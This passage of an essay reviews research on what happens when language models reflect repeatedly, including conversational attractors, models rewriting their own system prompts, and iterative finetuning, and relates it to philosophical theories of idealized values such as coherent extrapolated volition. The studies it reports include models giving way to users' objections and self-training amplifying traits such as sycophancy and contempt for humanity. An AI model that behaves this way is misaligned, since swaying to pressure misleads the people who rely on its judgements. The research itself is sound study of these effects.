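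Repeated reflection can mean three things here. In a conversation, only the text the model responds to changes. Training a model on its own answers changes the model itself. Longer reasoning about a single moral case gives the model more text to work from before it reaches a verdict, but the model normally starts from scratch on the next case.

### Where long conversations end

An *attractor* is a fixed point or cycle that a process moves towards from many different starting points. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for a looser kind of attractor, a region where a model's conversations regularly end whatever the topic. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, converted every response into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and subtracted the average for the topic.

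When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations started close together but ended in a different region for each model. Ko and Geiping reran some debates with three random seeds, which determine a model's random choices, and the debates ended in similar regions each time. Different models' conversations also separated when neither copy had a side to defend. So where a conversation ended depended on the model, not just on the topic or the assigned roles.

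Ko and Geiping's main statistic is weaker evidence than the repeated runs that the models end in different regions. It is the average squared distance between one model's end points and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the first model's own end points. All eight models scored above one, which Ko and Geiping take as evidence that the regions are separate. But the score can't fall below one even if two models end in exactly the same places. Suppose two models each finish half their conversations at 0 and half at 2. Each model's spread, the average squared distance of its end points from their midpoint, is 1. The squared distances between the two models' end points are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, so the score is 2. Four of the eight real models scored less than that.

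These regions reflect style as well as opinion. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 was the most argumentative. Ko and Geiping therefore also asked the models for their position on a five-point scale after every turn. When the models were not assigned sides, they settled at different positions. Grok was more supportive of the proposals, and Claude Haiku settled below the midpoint.

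When two different models debated each other, their final responses were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Across 17 pairings, the difference ranged from 68% closer to 1% further apart. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partner's usual end point, compared with 67% for GPT-4.1 nano. The Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral. Grok kept a strong position even as its responses came to resemble its opponent's, so more similar responses do not always mean agreement.

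Twenty turns may be too few to show where a conversation settles. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, ran 15 conversations of 1,000 rounds, using five models. In each conversation, three copies of the same model talked with no set topic. On a scale where 0 means the same meaning and 1 means unrelated, the last 500 rounds differed from the first ten by an average of 0.19. The models kept using new words but said similar things. In a separate comparison, Reddit discussions matched for topic and length varied more in meaning.

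Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways to make the conversations more varied, including increasing randomness and mixing models, and none worked reliably. A single model responding to itself showed a similar pattern, so the cause can't just be that models agree with one another too readily.

Some repeated tasks produce a true cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The wording came to alternate, with each version resembling the one two rounds earlier. The cycle continued when the researchers switched between models or changed the instructions. They attribute it to the old wording being a valid paraphrase of the new one, which makes it easy to go back. The pattern resembles the endless oscillation in the first section's equation, except that only the wording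 alternates and the meaning stays much the same.

### When a model rewrites its own instructions

A model's *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that it receives before a conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, started six models with an empty prompt and let them rewrite it repeatedly. In each round, a model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations, and either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. Some runs set no goal, while others asked the model to make itself happier or better. There were 54 runs, normally with a limit of 20 rounds. The table shows how many ended because the model chose to stop:

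| | No goal | Happier | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Stroganov concludes that whether a model stops depends more on the model than on its goal. That is true of the two Claude models and GPT-4o, but the goal made a large difference for Grok-4 and GPT-5.1. A model that has to improve itself can always find something to change, so it has less reason to stop than a model with no goal.

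Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 rounds, and the model was still revising its prompt. The prompt stayed between about 200 and 300 words long, but in a typical round about 30% of its distinct words were new. In one revision, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" became "Dynamic", while the eight sections stayed the same. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and remained after repeated revision. So a model can keep revising without its stated values drifting. But Stroganov analyzed only the text of the prompts, and a model may not behave as its prompt describes.

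Stopping doesn't prove that a model has reached a fixed point either. The Claude models themselves determined when they were finished, usually within three rounds. Researchers could test for a fixed point by restarting the process from the final prompt.

A model can reach a real fixed point and still be wrong. In *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025), three older models tried to improve their answers over ten rounds, in 144 sequences. Without outside help, the amount of text that changed per round fell by 55%, but answers to arithmetic and coding problems became no more accurate. A single outside check after a few rounds made the answers change more again. For moral questions, researchers have no answer key to show whether a model has settled on a mistake.

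### Training on a model's own answers

A small bias could grow if each new model learns from the previous one's answers. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven traits, including superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers trained models from the Qwen and Llama families to show a trait, trained new models on their answers, and repeated the process. They counted a trait as amplified if its score on a 1-to-100 scale rose at least 15 points above its initial level in the fourth cycle or later.

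In two of the paper's three methods, each cycle trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the previous model's output. Traits mostly faded or stayed at the same level, in some cases for 20 cycles. When the output was documents rather than chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. "Idempotent" in the title means that repeating an operation has no further effect, as happens at a fixed point.

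The rare amplifications were hard to reproduce. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but almost disappeared when it had learned from 26. Roe and colleagues also repeated some of the runs in which a trait had grown, ten times each, starting from the same first model and changing only the random seed afterwards. Optimism grew again in none of its ten repeats, and sycophancy in five of its ten. When a trait did become extreme, the answers usually stopped making sense. For example, the most optimistic model wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis.

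The third method, *direct preference optimization*, trains a model to favour some answers over others. Here the favoured answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Traits grew reliably when each cycle continued training the latest model, and the answers often remained fairly coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. Continuing from the latest model resembles b = 1 in the first section's equation, where repeated pushes add up.

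A judge that selects the training data can also push a trait in either direction. Suppose a model writes four answers that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for willingness to take risks. If the judge keeps the two boldest and the next model imitates them, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If it keeps the two most cautious, the average falls to 0.3. If all four score 0.5, the average stays the same whichever two it keeps. Training also changes the answers the judge sees next, which can change whether it favours the bolder ones. In experiments of this kind with small models, some runs moved up and others down even though they differed only in random seed, which is an extreme form of path dependence.

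### Thinking for longer about one case

Many current models can either answer at once or produce a chain of reasoning first. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared the two modes in five models on 100 moral scenarios, with 2,963 usable responses. Depending on the model, reasoning changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios and the ethical theory the model gave as its basis, such as utilitarianism, in 9% to 19%.

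Reasoning seemed to increase agreement among the models on the 21 scenarios where their immediate answers had differed. On average, 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models agreed before reasoning and 6.7 agreed after. But some increase was likely by chance, because these scenarios were chosen for their disagreement. Across all the scenarios, agreement barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It would have risen to about 0.84 if only the disputed scenarios had changed, so the models must have come to disagree on some scenarios where they had agreed.

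Most of this reflection was also short. Claude used an average of 33 tokens (words or parts of words) for reasoning, while Qwen used 2,639. Debate may change more verdicts. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Gemini and Claude models changed their first verdict on about a third of everyday dilemmas, although they chose from five verdicts and Madur's models chose from two.

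The wording of a case can affect a model's verdict more than reasoning about the case does. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) altered 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and collected 129,156 judgements of the altered versions from four models. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as the models contradicted themselves on the original text. Retelling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3%.

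The way the researchers asked for a verdict mattered even more. They tested three formats on a smaller sample, including one that gave the model the story without any instructions. The models reached the same verdict in all three formats only 35.7% of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from classifying the free-form answers, since two human annotators agreed on only 66% of those they checked. But even between the structured formats, which asked for an explicit verdict, the verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time.

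Training a model to be more consistent doesn't necessarily make its judgements better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight competing arguments at a time, compared their quality, and received rewards for the ones it preferred.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
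| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever person told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became less sensitive to the order of the options but no less inclined to side with the narrator, and it accepted the user's framing slightly more often. Adding four carefully chosen examples to the prompt, without any training, also reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order to 2.1%. A developer who tested only whether verdicts changed with the order could therefore mistake a superficial improvement for a more considered moral view.

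### Reasons, training or the format of the loop

Training clearly affects where repeated reflection ends, because different models finish in different places under the same procedure. The format also affects the outcome, because the same model can stop or continue depending on its goal, and paraphrasing produces cycles that other tasks may not. In the experiments in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, models passed a text along a chain, and more open-ended instructions pulled the text more strongly towards an attractor.

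Showing that reasons make a difference is harder. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told a small model to make its text less toxic, and the results settled within six rounds on average. When they gave it immoral instructions instead, its internal representation of the text also settled, but in a more toxic state. Liu and colleagues call the moral state "irreversible", yet a single immoral instruction made the representation much more toxic again. The model was following its latest instructions and would have converged whether or not they were good.

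Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used a better control in about 760,000 replays with eleven models. They replayed each exchange once with a user objecting to the model's answer and once with the objection deleted. Without such a control, random variation can look like a change of mind. For example, a model that calls an act wrong 70% of the time may first call it acceptable. If it then answered again without regard to its first answer, it would change its verdict 70% of the time, even with no objection.

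Objections still had an effect after this correction, and it was several times larger on cases where the model's own answers were already divided. But cases where a model had always given the same answer were so common that they contributed about half of the total effect in the three models most swayed by opposing opinions. A fairly confident opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 5 change its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than the control did, but a mild challenge that gave no opposing verdict added only 4.0 points.

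Huang and Zhang also tested whether models stood by their verdicts more firmly when the conversation included the models' reasons for them. The reasons reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3.1 points on average. Much of that reduction remained when the researchers replaced the reasons with text of the same length that claimed careful thought but contained no argument, so it came mostly from the length and form of the text.

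Researchers could apply the same idea to repeated reflection. They could start several models from the same position and give them good arguments, bad arguments or filler of equal length, in several formats and with many random seeds. If good arguments led the models to the same final position in every format, and filler didn't, that position would reflect reasons. If each model reached its own final position regardless of what it read, training would be the more likely explanation.

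A model that represents people's values would also need to be checked against those people's values, because its own can be stable but wrong. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave models personas based on profiles from the World Values Survey and had them hold repeated conversations. By the stricter of two measures, values drifted from those in the first two conversations in only 1.9% of cases for GPT-4o and 6.4% for Gemma-4-E4B. But compared with the original survey profiles, the mix of values across the personas had changed considerably, and combinations that were rare in the survey had become more common.

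## What value-extrapolation proposals require of reflection

Philosophers' theories of well-being and of reasons, and Yudkowsky's proposal for AI, all rely on idealized wishes, but in different ways. If reflection can end in several places, some of these proposals give no guidance, while others still give partial guidance.

### Asking a better-informed self

Someone may want to drink from a glass because they think it holds water when it holds bleach, so what is good for them can't simply be what they want now. In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt proposed counting only the desires that would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly thought about the relevant facts. Brandt needs this revision procedure to reach a fixed point. If a desire kept fading and coming back, we couldn't use his theory to decide whether to count it.

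*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by the LessWrong user crazy88 and a co-author, describes a further problem. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them already knows and doesn't want to look it up. Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed version would want the actual person to want. Philosophers call this informed version an *ideal advisor*.

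Railton's theory doesn't require different people to agree, because each person's advisor is a better-informed version of themselves. But each advisor has to give one answer. If two equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about whether that person should have children, the theory doesn't determine which choice is good for them. It still implies that drinking bleach is bad for them, because both versions would agree on that.

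Michael Smith's theory requires much more, because reflection has to produce convergence between people. On his account, someone has a reason to do something only if all fully rational people would want it done in that person's circumstances. Without that convergence, nobody has any reasons of the kind Smith describes.

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that full information is an unworkable standard. One objection is that people's outlooks change as they age, so an advisor based on someone at 20 may disagree with an advisor based on the same person at 50. Picking one seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one against the other.

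Sobel also argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unfit to judge another. An advisor might avoid this problem by living each life in turn, forgetting it, and recovering all the memories at the end. But remembering years in a monastery after a career in the army may be very different from having lived them with a monk's outlook. The process might also drive the advisor mad. Even a sane advisor, used to having a perfect mind, might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

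Connie Rosati doubts that such an advisor could exist. Norlin (1995), reviewing her work, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". The advisor would need different sensibilities to appreciate each life, and someone who could adopt both might have no personality left on which to base a preference. Rosati adds that people may not care what their advisor wants. Someone without empathy has no more reason to obey an empathetic advisor than someone who hates chocolate has to follow the dessert order of a chocolate-obsessed version of themselves.

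Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the advisor is hard to imagine. He suggests a more modest advisor, who knows everything the person is capable of knowing. This avoids the need for a superhuman mind, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer, because a person can learn the same facts in different orders.

David Velleman objects that people can vividly represent the same facts in many ways, which may produce different desires. Two experiments support him. People in Bonn, and philosophers choosing between medical programmes, chose differently when researchers presented the same facts in another way. If no way of presenting the facts is neutral, giving someone full and vivid information doesn't determine what they will want.

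### What coherent extrapolated volition requires

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for a very powerful AI. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*. For harder questions, the AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together.

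Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far the AI can trust such a prediction:

* *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Someone with a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow has some spread.
* *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A person who would reject a banana if they got one, and complain if they didn't, is muddled.
* *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible.

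Path dependence produces spread if the AI can't predict which path a person would take. A cycle over time also produces spread if the AI can't predict when the person would stop reflecting. An intransitive preference is a form of muddle.

*Coherence* is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky doesn't assume that everybody's wishes will agree. The AI acts only where they do, and it leaves options open where humanity's future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet.

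CEV therefore needs much less convergence than Smith's theory. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, suggests that nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI would then protect people from being turned into paperclips and not intervene in their choice of toppings.

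If people's extrapolated wishes agreed on nothing, Yudkowsky would want the AI to stop or call a programmer, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely". Arbital says developers should then reconsider how they defined extrapolation. It also warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one that finally passed would probably have flaws that nobody could see. Developers who keep trying until people's wishes agree may end up with a procedure that creates the agreement itself.

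Yudkowsky also suggests requiring less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill their lives with them. Later in the essay he questions giving the AI such rules from the start, because they could make a flawed starting procedure too hard to replace. He intends CEV only as a first step, which could end with people choosing a completely different system.

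Even one person's wishes may not cohere. An example on Arbital is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could offer all three together, predict which they would enjoy most, or let them choose and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. It could also work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. If their answer depended on how the AI explained the problem, it would go back to one of the simpler options. It might have to do so quite often, since the Ohio and Bonn experiments had such different results.

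### Several end points, or none

Writers on CEV often use "reflective equilibrium" to mean the final view someone would hold after considering every possible argument. But nobody has shown that people would reach such a view. Where they end up may depend on the order in which they consider the arguments, as it did in some computer models. They may also keep moving between positions as they reconsider arguments.

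Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to different self-consistent results, and doesn't mind which one we get as long as it is a "Nice Place to Live". But a result can be self-consistent without being nice, as Stuart Armstrong explains in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. Someone seeking a reflective equilibrium stops when their morality no longer makes them want to change it. By then they are judging the result only by their new values, not their original ones.

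Armstrong thinks mistakes make reflection more likely to stop too early. For example, balancing the preservation of human cultures against individual freedom is difficult. Abandoning one of them makes the problem much easier, and once you have, you probably won't want it back. Suppose each round of reflection has a 2% chance of dropping a particular value by mistake, and dropped values never return. The chance of having lost that value is 64% after 50 rounds and 87% after 100. More reflection therefore makes this error more likely, and the person ends up perfectly satisfied with the result.

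Armstrong suggests reducing errors, specifying more of the values in advance, staying close to the starting point, or learning to recognise bad end points. A commenter on his post proposed that reflection shouldn't be allowed to make a morality simpler. This rule would prevent people from losing a value by accident, but it could also block real improvements, such as giving up separate moral rules for people of different races, which makes a morality both simpler and better.

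Other readers doubted that values have any end point. If values are adaptations to people's surroundings, they will keep changing as society does. It might then be better to ask what kind of change people would approve of than where it should end.

### Choosing an idealization

Even if every way of reflecting had an end point, somebody would have to decide which one counts. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard its effect as brainwashing, but would call it insight after reading. Deciding whether the altruist's idealized self has read the novel is therefore partly a choice between altruism and egoism.

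Carlsmith argues that a neutral standard such as full information doesn't settle how people should reflect, because it doesn't tell them how to weigh intuitions against simple theories, or whether to decide with empathy or detachment. People could rely on their present views about how to reflect, but these may conflict, and people would have no way to discover that those views were wrong. They could instead use the method they would choose after reflecting, but Carlsmith considers this kind of self-approval too easy to obtain, since a successful brainwasher's victims would also approve of the method that changed them.

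It is also hard to say how much reflection is enough. If ten copies of a person should think for a thousand years, it is unclear why a hundred copies shouldn't think for a million. Carlsmith also trusts his imagined selves less as they become stranger. One has a brain the size of a galaxy and wants to replace a world of happy puppies with machinery whose purpose he can't explain to the present Carlsmith. Yudkowsky would call this a long-distance volition, and he too would be reluctant to follow it without a reason that people could understand.

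Carlsmith concludes that people have to create some of their values by choosing, and can't discover them all by asking what an idealized self would want. This is a strong objection to treating one idealized self as the final authority, but a weaker one to consulting several as advisers. As he points out, hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend his resources on eating bricks, so reflection can rule out some options even if it can't choose between the rest.

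### The case for convergence

There are still reasons to expect considerable agreement. Many moral disputes rest on factual mistakes, which better information would correct. People can also agree on a method before they agree on an answer. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the electron's mass but both trust experiments to settle it.

The case for convergence doesn't depend on objective moral truths. When people reflect, they often reach conclusions they could have defended to their former selves. If an intelligent person has thought about a question for years, we are more inclined to move towards their view than to expect them to move towards ours. If we had to put someone in charge of the world, many of us would care more about whether they would think hard about what is right than about their current opinions. Similar minds facing similar problems of living together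 might therefore arrive at similar values.

However, we may trust other people's reflection mainly because they share our culture. Social life may also lead people to agree on rules without agreeing on goals. For example, a society that ultimately values paperclips and one that ultimately values staples would probably both forbid theft, because it gets in the way of making either. But more reflection wouldn't help them agree on what to do with spare metal.

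Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that today's agreement is a poor guide to what people would want after much more reflection. Almost everyone values health and wealth, because these help with almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both, they can pursue what they value for its own sake. Someone who cares only about pleasure might choose uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, which could seem nearly worthless to someone who cares about satisfying preferences.

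Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart are less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so they may still be near the start.

Even two people who became classical utilitarians, wanting as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of minds produce them most efficiently. If these questions have no objective answers, it is hard to see why two people reflecting separately would settle them all in the same way. If they do have objective answers, people might still not act on them, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. People might also refuse to listen to their idealized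 selves. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the idealized self's task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

These arguments make complete agreement look unlikely. How much that matters depends on another of their assumptions, that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If many different futures would be almost equally good, people could disagree about the details and lose little.

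### Trading instead of agreeing

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial convergence, in which a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, reaches the right values and then trades with everyone else. For example, most people might be happy with a pleasant, familiar society throughout the Milky Way, while a few utilitarians want to create as much happiness as possible. If the utilitarians got all the other galaxies, both groups could have nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also use the same resources to meet both their goals. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they could create people who are both blissful and wise.

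Trade works less well when both groups want as much as they can get. If two religions each want to use every galaxy to worship their own god, neither has much to offer the other. Trade also becomes difficult if a few people hold all the power, because perhaps none of them holds the right values.

Threats are a more serious problem. People who don't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them in order to extort resources from people who do. A note added to Arbital in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with a related objection to one way of negotiating between people's extrapolated wishes. If the negotiations fail, one person chosen at random decides everything. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and that the others consider hell 100 times as bad as a good future is good. The value of a failed negotiation to them is

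0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would give the 1% all the resources in exchange for a promise not to create hell.

Trade works best if each person's values are fairly settled, though different people's values don't need to converge. Someone whose values cycle might give up a galaxy, then want it back and pay extra for it, like the student Lichtenstein turned into a money pump. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make unbreakable contracts possible. These would stop people from reneging on agreements, but would also bind them to ones they later reject for good reasons.

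MacAskill once estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value. Arguments like these led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

### One person with two end points

An invented case based on Armstrong's example shows what an AI could do for someone whose end point depends on the order of the arguments. Mara has to decide when children in an isolated religious community may leave school. The community wants them to leave at 12, while national law says 18. She cares equally about preserving cultures and about individual freedom, so each starts with 50 points out of 100. She then considers two arguments:

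* **Culture:** The community won't survive if its teenagers attend ordinary schools, and nobody can bring back a culture that has died out.
* **Freedom:** Children who know only one way of life can't freely choose it.

Each argument moves 20 points to the value it supports. Mara drops any value that falls below 35 points, because dropping it makes the decision easy. Arguments based on a dropped value no longer sway her.

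| Order | After the first argument | After dropping a value | After the second argument | Leaving age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture first | culture 70, freedom 30 | culture 100, freedom 0 | no change | 12 |
| Freedom first | culture 30, freedom 70 | culture 0, freedom 100 | no change | 18 |

Both results are fixed points. Mara won't change her mind however often she rereads the two arguments, and she can truthfully say she has considered both sides.

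If the AI acts only on the overlap, as CEV would, it can make sure children learn to read before they are 12, since both versions of Mara want this. It never has to impose something that one of them rejects. But the overlap doesn't settle what to do about the years between 12 and 18, which is what she has to decide. The overlap also tends to shrink as the AI considers more paths. If each end point has an independent 90% chance of supporting a policy, the chance that all of them support it is 35% with ten end points and 12% with twenty.

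Averaging the two ages always gives an answer, in this case 15. But three years in an ordinary school may be enough to draw many teenagers away from the community, without being enough to qualify them for a job outside it. The two versions of Mara might rate the options like this:

| Leaving age | Culture first | Freedom first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

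The average age is the worst option. Averaging the ratings avoids that age but leaves 12 and 18 tied. Averaging them also assumes that 10 points mean the same to both versions. If the version that heard the freedom argument first used a scale up to 20, its preference would win.

crazy88 and the co-author consider a parliament instead, in which versions of a person from different times and paths vote and trade. The result then depends on who gets a seat. If seven of ten simulated Maras happened to hear the culture argument first, they would outvote the other three. If most paths drove people mad, a randomly chosen parliament would be mad too. And if the simulations were detailed enough, the simulated people might themselves deserve moral consideration.

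The AI could also let the present Mara choose the path. She might sensibly decide to weigh both arguments together, in which case they would cancel out and she would keep both values. She would still have to decide on an age, but she wouldn't have lost a value by accident. But if she knows where each path leads, choosing a path amounts to choosing the answer before doing the reflection meant to inform it, and if she doesn't know, she is choosing blindly. Her present ideas about how to reflect may also be mistaken, as Carlsmith points out. This approach suits people who already have firm values and could lose a lot by following an unfamiliar procedure. It is less useful to people who want to work out what to value by reflecting.

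Finally, the AI could keep the decision open. Mara might hear a better argument or think of another solution, such as a secondary school run by the community. But one of the two rules has to apply in the meantime. If the law stays at 18, the community may die out before she decides. If she lets children leave school at 12 and offers them free schooling as adults, the community may survive, but some of those children will reach adulthood without the education they needed to choose another life.
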